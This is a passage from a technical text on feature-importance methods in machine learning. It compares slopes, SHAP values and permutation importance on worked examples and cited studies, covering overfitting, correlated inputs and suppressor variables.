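The inputs $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ don't interact with any other input, so their SHAP values equal their main effects, which are $20\big[(x_3-\tfrac12)^2 - \tfrac1{12}\big]$, $10(x_4-\tfrac12)$ and $5(x_5-\tfrac12)$. The mean absolute values are 1.28, 2.5 and 1.25. The variances are 2.22, 8.33 and 2.08, and doubling them gives the permutation importances.

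The integrals for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are more complicated. Each variable has a main effect with variance 4.70, and their interaction adds 1.79, so the total effect of each is 6.49. The mean absolute SHAP value of each, 1.90, comes from numerical integration.

| Input | Root-mean-square slope | Mean absolute SHAP | Permutation importance | Total effect, share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$ (each) | 12.3 | 1.90 | 13.0 | 27.2% |
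| $x_3$ | 11.5 | 1.28 | 4.4 | 9.3% |
| $x_4$ | 10 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 35.0% |
| $x_5$ | 5 | 1.25 | 4.2 | 8.7% |
| $x_6$ to $x_{10}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

SHAP and permutation importance rank all the variables in the same order, with $x_4$ first. Partial derivatives rank $x_4$ behind $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. They overrate the parabola in $x_3$, as they did the one in the cube-root function, because it contributes only as much variance as a straight line with a slope of 5.2.

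### Why accurate predictions can have wrong slopes

Training adjusts a model until its outputs are close to the recorded outputs. It does not compare slopes with the true slopes, so the model's slopes are accurate only to the extent that matching the outputs requires.

Suppose a learning method recovers Friedman's function perfectly from 200 rows but also includes ten extra terms in the irrelevant input $x_6$, the waves $\sqrt2\cos(\pi k x_6)$ for $k = 1, \dots, 10$, with coefficients fitted by least squares. Because $x_6$ carries no signal, these terms fit noise, and each coefficient is around $1/\sqrt{200} = 0.07$ in size, regardless of the wave's frequency. On held-out data the waves add about 0.05 to the mean squared error, which is 1 for the generating function itself. The model therefore explains 95.8% of the variance instead of 96.0%, a difference that is easy to miss.

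The slopes are another matter. Differentiating the $k$-th wave multiplies its size by $\pi k$, so the fast waves dominate. The mean squared slope in $x_6$ is on average

$$\frac{\pi^2}{200}\,(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 10^2) \approx 19,$$

which gives a root-mean-square slope of about 4.4. The relevant input $x_5$ has 5. With twenty waves instead of ten, the slope score of $x_6$ reaches about 12 and passes that of $x_4$, while the model still explains 95.5% of the variance. Relevant inputs are not safe either. Ten such waves in $x_5$, on top of the correct straight line, would raise its root-mean-square slope from 5 to about 6.6.

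Smoothness limits the damage. Let $g$ be the model's error along one input, and suppose it never exceeds $\delta$ in size and its second derivative never exceeds $M$. Moving a distance $h$ changes $g$ by $g'h$, give or take $\tfrac12Mh^2$, and the change cannot be larger than $2\delta$. Hence $|g'| \le 2\delta/h + Mh/2$. The best choice of $h$ is $2\sqrt{\delta/M}$, which gives

$$|g'| \le 2\sqrt{\delta M}.$$

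With $M = 40$, the curvature of the parabola in Friedman's function, a model that is within 0.1 of the truth everywhere can have slopes that are wrong by up to 4. Reducing the maximum slope error tenfold, to 0.4, would take an output error a hundred times smaller, 0.001.

With enough data and little noise the slopes do come out right. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 25 units on 100,000 rows of

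$$Y = 8 + X_1^2 + X_2X_3 + \cos X_4 + e^{X_5X_6} + 0.1X_7 + \varepsilon,$$

with eight independent inputs uniform on $(-1, 1)$, of which $X_8$ is irrelevant, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They report the network's mean squared slopes, along with a leave-one-out score: the rise in error after dropping an input and training again. The exact values follow from the formula.

| Input | Mean squared slope, exact | Mean squared slope, network | Total effect, exact | Leave-one-out score |
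|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1.333 | 1.31 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| $X_2$, $X_3$ | 0.333 | 0.332, 0.331 | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| $X_4$ | 0.273 | 0.267 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| $X_5$, $X_6$ | 0.487 | 0.480, 0.479 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| $X_7$ | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0033 | 0.0035 |
| $X_8$ | 0 | 0.000004 | 0 | 0.000003 |

The slope score of every relevant input is within about 2% of the true value. But this test was easy, because the ratio of noise variance to number of rows drives overfitting in the wave example, and that ratio is five million times smaller here.

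Horel and Giesecke remark that the leave-one-out score "discounts the influence" of $X_1$, which their slopes rank first. The table suggests instead that both scores are accurate but measure different things. With independent inputs, leaving one out raises the loss by exactly its total effect, and $X_1$ enters through a parabola, like $x_3$ in Friedman's function.

### Decision trees and finite steps

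A collection of decision trees can fit Friedman's function well, but because its output is a staircase, its root-mean-square slope is 0 for all ten inputs. Anyone who wants slopes from trees has to take a finite step $h$ and compute

$$\frac{f(x_j + h/2) - f(x_j - h/2)}{h}.$$

The size of the step matters a great deal. Suppose the trees approximate the line $10x_4$ by a staircase with a jump of 0.1 at every 0.01. A step shorter than 0.01 either crosses one jump or none:

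| Step $h$ | Rows whose step crosses a jump | Mean estimated slope | Root-mean-square estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 10 | 31.6 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10 | 10 |

The mean finite-difference slope is correct for every step size $h$, but the root-mean-square slope grows like $1/\sqrt h$ as $h$ shrinks, although the function is flat between jumps. A real tree ensemble has uneven jumps, so the step should span several of them.

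A step can also be too long. For a sine wave, a step of one full period gives a slope of zero everywhere. Near the ends of an input's range, a long step goes outside the data, where a tree's output stays flat, so the estimated slope is too small.

Permutation importance is a kind of finite difference. Shuffling moves each row from its own value of $x_j$ to another row's value, a step of random and usually long length, and the method does not divide by that length. It therefore works for trees without adjustment. SHAP also compares outputs at separate points, so it works with a tree's piecewise-constant predictions too.

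### What an overfitted model does with irrelevant inputs

The model with ten waves in $x_6$ uses an input that the generating function ignores. Its average scores for $x_6$ show how differently the methods react:

| Score | $x_5$, generating function | $x_6$, generating function | $x_6$, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square slope | 5 | 0 | about 4.4 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.25 | 0 | about 0.18 |
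| Permutation importance, training data | 4.17 | 0 | about 0.10 |
| Permutation importance, held-out data | 4.17 | 0 | 0 |

The 4.4 and the 0.18 are correct for the trained model but wrong for the generating function, as with the irrelevant input in the linear example.

On held-out data, the expected permutation importance of $x_6$ is zero for any model, however badly it overfits. Because $x_6$ is independent of the other inputs and of the output, shuffling it among held-out rows leaves the data's distribution, and so the model's expected error, unchanged. This argument would fail if $x_6$ were correlated with a relevant input. It also fails on training data, because the model was fitted to those rows. The model's waves match the noise that happened to go with each value of $x_6$, and shuffling destroys the match.

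#### Training data or held-out data?

Christoph Molnar gives an extreme example in *Feature Importance*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning. He drew 200 rows with 50 random inputs and an unrelated random output, and trained a support vector machine, a flexible regression method. Its mean absolute error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on new data, slightly worse than the 0.78 from always predicting zero. He measured permutation importance as the error after shuffling an input divided by the error before, so 1 means unimportant. Many inputs looked important on the training data. The top one, X42, had a ratio of 1.21 there and 1.04 on new data.

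The ratios exaggerate the contrast. Converting them back to absolute errors shows that shuffling X42 raised the error by about 0.06 on the training data and 0.03 on the new data. The expected rise on new data is zero, so the 0.03 is presumably due to chance in a single set of 200 rows.

Molnar argued both for and against computing permutation importance on training data. Errors on training data are too optimistic, so importances based on them mislead. But a plot of the model's average output against X42 showed that the model did rely on it, which the test-data score does not show. People also like to train the final model on all their data, which leaves no held-out rows. He had no definite answer at that stage. A later edition of the chapter, *Permutation Feature Importance*, recommends unseen data and suggests SHAP instead for readers who want to know which inputs a model used.

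Dankers, in *PFI*, a seminar chapter on the same question, shows that overfitting inflates the training-data scores of relevant inputs too. He trained boosted trees to predict a yes/no outcome derived from $1 + 2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 + 4x_4$. With a well-tuned model, the largest importance ratio was 2.4 on test data and 4 on training data. When he made the model overfit, the test scores hardly changed, but the training scores covered a much wider range. The order of the inputs stayed the same throughout. He recommends using training data to measure how much the model relies on an input, and test data to measure how much the input helps on new cases.

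The advice about test data is sound, but to measure how much a model relies on an input, it is better to compute the error against the model's own predictions than against the recorded outputs. The score then does not mix the model's reliance on the input with its fit to particular rows. If a model reproduces its training outputs exactly, the two scores are the same on the training data. Importance computed on training data can still help diagnose overfitting. According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), inputs that are important on training data but not on validation data may be a source of it.

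#### A benchmark with a zero coefficient

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, built a test function from four one-input terms and gave a fifth input, $x_5$, a coefficient of zero:

$$y = \sin 2x_4 + x_2^3 + |x_1| + e^{x_3} + 0\,x_5 + \text{noise}.$$

The study generated 1,000 rows with a noise level of 0.01, trained neural networks on 80% of them, and computed three explanations for the 200 held-out rows, repeating everything with three random seeds. The explanations came from Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and the study's own method, NObSP, which splits the network's prediction into one curve per input and a remainder for interactions.

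| Method | Mean absolute attribution to $x_5$ | Match with the true one-input terms ($R^2$) | Match of the summed attributions with the network's output ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NObSP | 0.009 | 0.989 | 0.975 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.014 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.022 | 0.922 | 1.000 |

Caicedo and colleagues call the attribution to $x_5$ a false positive, which is right only with respect to the generating function. With five inputs, Kernel SHAP can use all 32 subsets, and it then gives exactly zero to any input the network ignores. Integrated gradients also gives an input zero when the network's slope in that input is zero. So the 0.014 and 0.022 most likely arise because the network fitted a little noise through $x_5$.

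The last two columns support the same conclusion. NObSP comes closest to the generating function but leaves part of the network's behaviour unexplained. The other two methods account for all of the network's output, including any errors. NObSP may therefore suit a reader who wants to learn about the data here better than one who has to audit the network. All three methods attribute very little to $x_5$.

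#### Which models suffer most

Learning methods differ in how much they use irrelevant inputs. *Effect of Irrelevant Features* describes a simulation that added more and more of them. Neural networks and support vector machines had the lowest error at the start and some of the highest by the end. Random forests were mediocre throughout, but the extra inputs did not make them worse.

A random forest's scores can be biased even when its accuracy is stable. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, reports that SHAP values in random forests favour high-entropy inputs, roughly those with many distinct values. These inputs offer more places to split, and so more chances to fit noise. In Friedman's function all ten inputs are continuous, so the bias affects them alike, but an irrelevant binary input would probably receive less undeserved credit than $x_6$. Loecher shrinks the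 SHAP values by splitting the sample, which also shows for each input separately whether the model has overfitted.

### Variation between training runs

Training again on a fresh sample of 200 rows changes the coefficient of every wave in $x_6$ and flips its sign half the time. It therefore matters whether one averages the models or their scores. In the average of 20 such models, the waves largely cancel, and the root-mean-square slope in $x_6$ is about 1 instead of 4.4. The average of the 20 scores is still 4.4, because squares and absolute values cannot cancel. Similarly, the mean absolute SHAP value would be about 0.04 for the average model, while the average of the 20 scores would stay at 0.18.

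With real data there is usually only one sample. Retraining on it from different random starting weights shows how much variation comes from the training procedure, and averaging those models removes that variation. Averaging does not remove the waves that fit the noise in the sample, because every run uses the same data. Scores that barely change between runs may therefore still misrepresent the generating function.

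Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data*, noted that permutation importance lacked a theory connecting it to the process that generated the data. Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, make the related point that any estimate of a slope's variance has to allow for variability due to training, especially when training uses random batches of data.

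### Testing whether a score differs from zero

A squared or absolute score cannot be negative, so an irrelevant input nearly always gets a positive score. A significance test is based on the distribution of the score for an irrelevant input, which shows how large a score chance alone would produce. The test is about whether the generating function depends on the input. The trained network needs no such test, because its slope in $x_6$ is plainly not zero.

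Horel and Giesecke derive that distribution for the mean squared slope. As the dataset and the hidden layer grow together, the network's error behaves like a random function, whose squared slope gives the distribution of the score. The theory covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. It also requires the generating function's derivatives to stay within a fixed bound, up to an order that grows with the number of inputs. The cube-root function has an infinite mean squared slope, so the theory does not cover it.

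The bound is unknown in practice, so they estimate it by adding several inputs of pure noise to the data, training the network on all the inputs, and measuring how large the slopes of the noise inputs become. The same method can be used with real data and any importance score.

They repeated the experiment with eight inputs on 250 data sets, testing at the 5% level. The test detected all seven relevant inputs every time. It wrongly flagged $X_8$ in 35% of the data sets when they computed the distribution from a series of waves, and in none when they approximated it with 500 random networks. A test at the 5% level should flag an irrelevant input 5% of the time, so the second version, whose result they describe as perfect, is too strict. That did no harm here because the weakest relevant input, $X_7$, had a score about 2,400 times that of $X_8$, but with noisier data a strict test might miss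 weak inputs. An ordinary $t$-test in a linear model reliably found only $X_7$.

On real data with 76,247 house sales and 68 inputs, their test found only four inputs insignificant. With that many rows, almost any real dependence is significant, however small, so the test can be used to remove inputs but not to rank them.

To estimate the null distribution, Mandel and Barnett shuffle the column of input $j$, train a new network on the shuffled data, and record its mean squared slope in that input. They repeat this 500 times, and the p-value is the proportion of these scores that exceed the original network's score. Permutation importance also shuffles a column, but it does so after training and keeps the same model. Mandel and Barnett's test needs a new network for every shuffle, so testing all ten of Friedman's inputs would mean training 5,000 networks. However, it doesn't require a theory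 of how networks converge.

With 500 rows and independent inputs, the test at the 5% level flagged an irrelevant input in 2.4% to 5.6% of simulations, depending on the function and the number of hidden layers. When the output depended on products of inputs cut off at zero, the test detected real effects far more often than tests based on linear or additive models.

They also test whether a relationship is linear, which the standard deviation of the slopes judges only roughly. They fit a smooth curve to the deviations of the slopes from their mean and compare its coefficients with those from data in which they have forced the relationship to be linear. On

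$$y = 0.2\,\big({-x_1} + x_2^2 - x_3^3 + \sin 2x_4 - |x_5|\big) + \varepsilon$$

the test called $x_1$ nonlinear in 5% of simulations, as it should. It detected the square and the cube every time, the sine in 86% of cases and the absolute value in 94%. The last of these is the shape that gives a flat α-curve and so looks linear by that method.

Permutation importance on held-out data allows a simpler check, because its expected value for an irrelevant input is known to be zero. The score is an average over rows, so its standard error can be calculated from the spread of the individual differences. For the model with ten waves in $x_6$, 1,000 held-out rows and one shuffle give a standard error of about 0.02. An irrelevant input should therefore usually score within 0.04 of zero, while the 0.10 from the training data would look like a real effect. The check treats the model as fixed, so it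 shows whether this model predicts better because of the input. A relevant input that the model failed to use would also score zero.

All of these figures are for independent inputs. When Mandel and Barnett correlated the inputs, the false alarm rate of their association test rose from 5% to 9% at an average correlation of 0.13, and to 32% at 0.60. They attribute the increase to the shuffling, which breaks the tested input's link with the other inputs as well as with the output.

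## Correlated inputs

Mandel and Barnett's false alarms came from inputs that overlap, and the exact scores worked out so far all assume that inputs do not. In most real data they do: taller people weigh more, and warm months are also bright ones. A very small case is enough to show what changes. Take

$$f = x_1$$

and add a second input, $x_2$, which the function does not use. Both are standard normal, and their correlation is 0.9. By the formula $x_2$ is irrelevant, yet it is a good stand-in for $x_1$. The best guess at $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $0.9x_2$, and it leaves only $1 - 0.81 = 19\%$ of the variance of $x_1$ unexplained.

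### Two versions of SHAP

The slopes are 1 and 0, whatever the correlation. SHAP values depend on how one fills in the absent inputs. Averaging over background rows gives interventional SHAP values, and averaging over only the plausible values gives conditional ones. With correlated inputs, the two versions assign different average predictions $v(S)$:

| Inputs present | Interventional | Conditional |
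|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | 0 | $0.9x_2$ |
| both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

Each input comes first in half of the orders. In the interventional version, adding $x_2$ never changes anything, so its SHAP value is 0 and that of $x_1$ is $x_1$. In the conditional version,

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.9x_2 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_1) = 0.45x_2, \qquad \phi_1 = \tfrac12x_1 + \tfrac12(x_1 - 0.9x_2) = x_1 - 0.45x_2.$$

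The SHAP value of $x_2$ is almost half of $x_2$ itself, even though $x_2$ does not appear in the function. This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, because knowing $x_2$ changes the payoff here.

Permutation importance also has two versions. Shuffling $x_1$ among all the rows raises the squared error by 2, twice the variance of $x_1$. Shuffling $x_1$ only among rows with the same $x_2$ raises the error by 0.38, because the variance of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is 0.19. Shuffling $x_2$ does not change the error in either version.

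### Two functions that fit the same data

Now compare $f$ with $g = (x_1+x_2)/2$. On these data the two differ by $(x_1-x_2)/2$, which has a variance of only 0.05, so $g$ explains 95% of the variance of $f$. Their scores are much further apart:

| Score | $x_1$ in $f$ | $x_2$ in $f$ | Each input in $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
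| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Permutation importance, plain | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance, conditional | 0.38 | 0 | 0.095 |

Each number is correct for its own function, so an analyst has to rule out one of the two functions to know which explanation correctly describes the generating function.

The amount of data needed to rule out $g$ grows with the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. In a linear regression with noise of standard deviation 1, separating a coefficient of 0 for $x_2$ from one of 0.5 at two standard errors takes about 84 rows at a correlation of 0.9 and about 800 at 0.99. If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, no number of rows is enough. Flexible models need more rows because they have more to estimate. When the data can't distinguish the two functions, the choice depends on something else, such as a penalty on the squared coefficients,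 which favours $g$ because its squared coefficients add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

The conditional SHAP values of $f$ and $g$ are more similar than the interventional ones because they use only plausible cases, where $f$ and $g$ nearly agree. Interventional values and plain shuffling also use implausible cases such as $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = -2$, where $f$ is 2 and $g$ is 0. Partial derivatives are evaluated at real rows, but each one compares a row with a neighbour that differs in only one input, and real neighbouring rows usually differ in more than one.

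### Shuffling forces models to extrapolate

The gap between $x_1$ and $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.45 in the real rows and 1.41 after $x_1$ is shuffled. About a third of the shuffled rows have a gap so large that fewer than 0.3% of real rows reach it. A trained model still returns a prediction for these rows, but nothing in its training ensures that the prediction is accurate.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, measured the damage in a simulation, which they later published with Siyu Zhou as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021). The function is

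$$y = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\varepsilon,$$

where each input is uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated. To link them, one draws two normal variables with correlation 0.9 and recodes each to be uniform, a construction known as a Gaussian copula. They trained random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear models on 2,000 rows, 50 times over, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance.

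With independent inputs, all three kinds of model gave the same order. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, the linear models kept that order, but the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and frequently above $x_9$. The exact importance of a uniform input is a sixth of its squared coefficient, which is 0.17 for $x_1$ and 0.24 for $x_9$. Any ranking that puts $x_1$ above $x_9$ has therefore inflated $x_1$ relative to $x_9$ by more than 44%. This inflation requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model, and shuffling the inputs of the generating function itself does not produce it.

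In a second run, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, the same as that of $x_8$, so the two inputs should rank fourth from the bottom on average. With weak correlations, the inflation disappeared as the sample grew. With strong ones it shrank, but the two inputs still ranked too high even with 5,000 rows.

To find the cause, they trained forests on 200 rows of $y = x_1$ plus noise, with an irrelevant $x_2$ correlated with $x_1$ at 0.9. The forests' output depended on $x_1$ alone where there were data, but on both inputs in the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low. A tree can only predict an average of training rows, and a leaf that covers an empty corner extends there from one of the two corners that hold data. At $(0.1, 0.9)$, where the correct output is 0.1, some trees use a leaf from the low corner and predict about 0.1, while others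 use one from the high corner and predict about 0.9. If the trees divide evenly, the forest predicts about 0.5. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many rows into the empty corners, so the forest's output changes even though $x_2$ has no effect on $y$.

Neural networks went wrong in a different way. Their predictions in the empty corners varied widely from one trained network to the next, and this random variation also counts as importance. *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks* (Fluri, 2024) reports a similar effect of correlation in a broader test of five attribution methods, including two estimates of SHAP values. The attributions matched the known coefficients well when the inputs were weakly correlated and much less well as the correlations grew. Adding irrelevant inputs made little difference.

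Shuffling can mislead even when the model extrapolates sensibly. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, worked out the plain permutation importance that a linear model gives an irrelevant input on unlimited held-out data. For two standard normal inputs with correlation $\rho$, where the output depends on $x_1$ with coefficient $w_1$ and the model has learned $\hat w_1$ and $\hat w_2$, their formula becomes

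$$\mathrm{PI}_2 = 2\,\hat w_2\,\rho\,(w_1 - \hat w_1).$$

Suppose the generating function is $x_1$ and the model is $0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2$. The permutation importance of $x_2$ is $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.072$. This is nine times the model's squared error in excess of the noise, which is 0.008. If the inputs were independent, the importance of $x_2$ would be zero, as it was for the overfitted model of Friedman's function.

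### Conditional permutation and retraining

One remedy is to shuffle only the part of an input that the other inputs don't predict. Chamma and colleagues train a second model, a random forest, to predict input $j$ from the other inputs. They subtract the prediction from each value, shuffle the remainders among the rows, and add them back to the predictions. In the running example, every row keeps its $0.9x_2$ and receives the remainder of another row.

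Redrawing $x_2$ from its distribution given $x_1$ restores the guarantee for irrelevant inputs. If the output does not depend on $x_2$ once $x_1$ is known, the redraw does not change the joint distribution of $x_1$, $x_2$ and the output. The expected error of any model on held-out data therefore stays the same, and the 0.072 becomes 0.

In their first experiment, the data had 300 rows and 100 inputs in ten blocks, with correlations of up to 0.8 inside each block, and only five inputs mattered. Plain and conditional permutation, both applied to neural networks, separated relevant from irrelevant inputs almost equally well. In the significance tests, however, the plain version flagged irrelevant inputs more often than the intended 5% as the correlation rose, while the conditional version kept to that rate at every correlation. In such data, switching to conditional permutation might do little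 to improve a ranking of the inputs, but it would help a lot in deciding which inputs matter at all.

Shuffling remainders can still produce impossible values, because a large remainder added to a large prediction may exceed anything in the data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, therefore transform each input to a normal distribution, shuffle the remainders on that scale, and transform back. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the inputs, but this guarantee does not extend to other kinds of dependence.

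Horel and Giesecke used another remedy, the leave-one-out score, which is the increase in error after dropping the input and retraining. Without $x_1$, the best model is $0.9x_2$ and the error rises by 0.19, half the conditional permutation importance. Hooker and Mentch tried both remedies, along with two hybrids that shuffle or redraw the column before retraining. On data sets of 200 rows, all four methods ranked the inputs in the same order for forests, networks and linear models, apart from random variation.

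That order differs from the order of the coefficients because all four remedies measure what an input adds to the others. On a scale where $x_3$ scores 1, conditional permutation of the generating function gives $x_7$ a score of 0.25 and $x_1$ only about 0.20, since $x_2$ can replace most of $x_1$. So $x_1$ ranks below $x_7$ despite having twice its coefficient. If two inputs are exact copies, each scores zero, however much the output depends on them. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated inputs together as a check. For $x_1 + x_2$ with standard normal inputs and a correlation of 0.9, dropping either input raises the mean squared error by 0.19, and dropping both raises it by 3.8.

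On real records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under plain shuffling but near the bottom when the model was retrained after shuffling. The data set also includes the "feels-like" temperature, which probably explains the drop, so the low rank is not evidence that people ignore the weather.

These methods take more computation than plain shuffling. Conditional permutation requires one additional model per input, though it can be small. Retraining requires fitting the full model again for each input. In the simulation, Hooker and Mentch could calculate the distribution of $x_1$ given $x_2$ exactly, but with real data one has to estimate it, and errors in the estimate affect the scores.

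### The argument over which SHAP values to use

SHAP values also have conditional and interventional versions, and researchers disagree about which to use. Sarpong and Commey describe both positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that using conditional values confuses association with causation, and recommended the interventional version for nearly every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, objected that the interventional version evaluates the model at cases that never occur and can produce implausibly large attributions for strongly correlated inputs.

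Much of the disagreement is about whether an input can matter if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a lender leaves ethnicity out of its model but keeps the postcode. Conditional values would give ethnicity some credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes one side that welcomes this as a way to uncover indirect influence and another that finds it paradoxical. The running example shows a limit to the first view, because the $0.45x_2$ comes entirely from the correlation and so cannot show whether anyone chose $x_1$ as a substitute for $x_2$. The credit also depends on which inputs are included in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the explanation, it received conditional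 SHAP values and the other inputs lost importance.

They supported their view that the choice depends on the application with two experiments. In the first, they took a logistic regression that predicts loan default and replaced each applicant's inputs with their averages, starting with the input that had the highest SHAP value. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than the conditional one. But in a linear model, an input's interventional SHAP value is exactly how much the prediction, here the log-odds, falls when one sets that input to its mean, so the interventional ranking could not have done worse. The experiment is best read as an illustration of what interventional SHAP values measure.

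The second, more informative experiment used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. A lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero, tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, sometimes including the gene that affects the response. Conditional SHAP values share the credit within the group, and ranking genes by them found more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, whatever the length of the list. Using an elastic net, which spreads coefficients over correlated inputs during training, also improved the interventional ranking. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours.

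Sharing credit is a sensible hedge when the next step is to test the top candidates in a laboratory, but it doesn't recover the generating function. Conditional SHAP gives the irrelevant $x_2$ a mean absolute value of 0.36 even when the model is exactly $f = x_1$, so improving the model can't remove this credit. Conditional values are "true to the data" in the sense that they reflect which inputs carry information about the output. Interventional values correctly show which inputs appear in the formula if the model is right, but correlated data make it hard to fit the right model.

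### Discarding inputs by their average SHAP value

Analysts often drop inputs whose mean absolute SHAP value is close to zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this can fail for interventional SHAP values. They used a linear program to construct a function on ring-shaped data in which one input has a SHAP value of exactly zero at every data point, although the output depends on it.

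A smaller example does the same. Let $x_1$ be −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and let $x_2$ be 1 when $x_1 = 0$ and 0 otherwise. The model is

$$f = x_1(1 - 4x_2).$$

In every real row with $x_2 = 1$, $x_1$ is 0, so on the data $f$ is simply equal to $x_1$. The background average with $x_1$ known is $\tfrac12x_1 + \tfrac12(-3x_1) = -x_1$, because half of the background rows have $x_2 = 1$. With only $x_2$ known, the average is 0. Hence

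$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(-x_1 - 0) + \tfrac12(f - 0) = \tfrac12(-x_1 + x_1) = 0$$

in every real row, and $x_2$ receives the entire prediction. An analyst would discard the only input that matters. The cause is the model's output at combinations such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$, which never occur. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a neat cancellation, but someone with something to hide could build it in, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention earlier work that used the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

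Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before running the SHAP software, so that the rows cover all combinations of the inputs' values. In the small example, a quarter of the shuffled rows have $x_1 = \pm1$ and $x_2 = 1$. The SHAP value of $x_1$ has absolute value 2 in those rows, so its mean absolute value over all rows rises from 0 to 0.5.

They prove that an input can be dropped with little error if its mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is small enough. If the model has $d$ inputs and its outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the mean absolute SHAP value of input $j$ there is at most $\epsilon$, then some function without that input differs from the model by a mean squared error of at most $d^2\epsilon$. The inputs are independent after the shuffling, so a SHAP value is a sum of uncorrelated Hoeffding terms, each divided by the number of inputs it involves,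 which is at most $d$. Its mean square is therefore at least $T_j/d^2$, where $T_j$ is the total effect. No SHAP value exceeds 1 in size, so its mean square is also at most its mean absolute value, and hence at most $\epsilon$.

The guarantee is weak in practice. The variance of an output between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so with ten inputs the bound is uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below 0.0025. To guarantee a typical error of no more than 0.1, $\epsilon$ would have to be at most 0.0001. The bound also covers only the average error over the shuffled rows, and when the inputs are strongly correlated, the real rows fill only a small part of that space. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the theorem to Kernel SHAP, with an additional term for sampling error. They say that better methods exist for eliminating inputs and that their result is meant for people who will use SHAP for this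 anyway.

### Suppressors

So far the extra input has been one that carries information about the output but is not used. The reverse also happens. Let $z$ and $d$ be independent standard normal variables, and let

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = z.$$

For example, $x_1$ might be a measurement of $y$ that contains a disturbance, and $x_2$ a separate reading of the disturbance. $x_2$ is independent of $y$, so it can't help predict $y$ on its own, but the best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which predicts $y$ perfectly. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor.

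| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | −1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Permutation importance, plain | 4 | 2 |
| Permutation importance, conditional | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in error after dropping and retraining | 1 | 0.5 |

Every score marks $x_2$ as important, including those designed for correlated inputs. Tripling the disturbance changes the plain permutation importances to 20 and 18 but leaves $y$ and the model's accuracy unchanged.

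Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard this as a failure. They propose that a method should rate an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the output, which they argue is how people read importance scores. A researcher who sees $x_2$ near the top of a list may start looking for a link between it and $y$ that does not exist. A doctor may distrust a good model because it relies on something with no known connection to the disease. They give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to judge whether a reading is high. Similarly, a hiring model may use a protected attribute only to remove its influence from other inputs.

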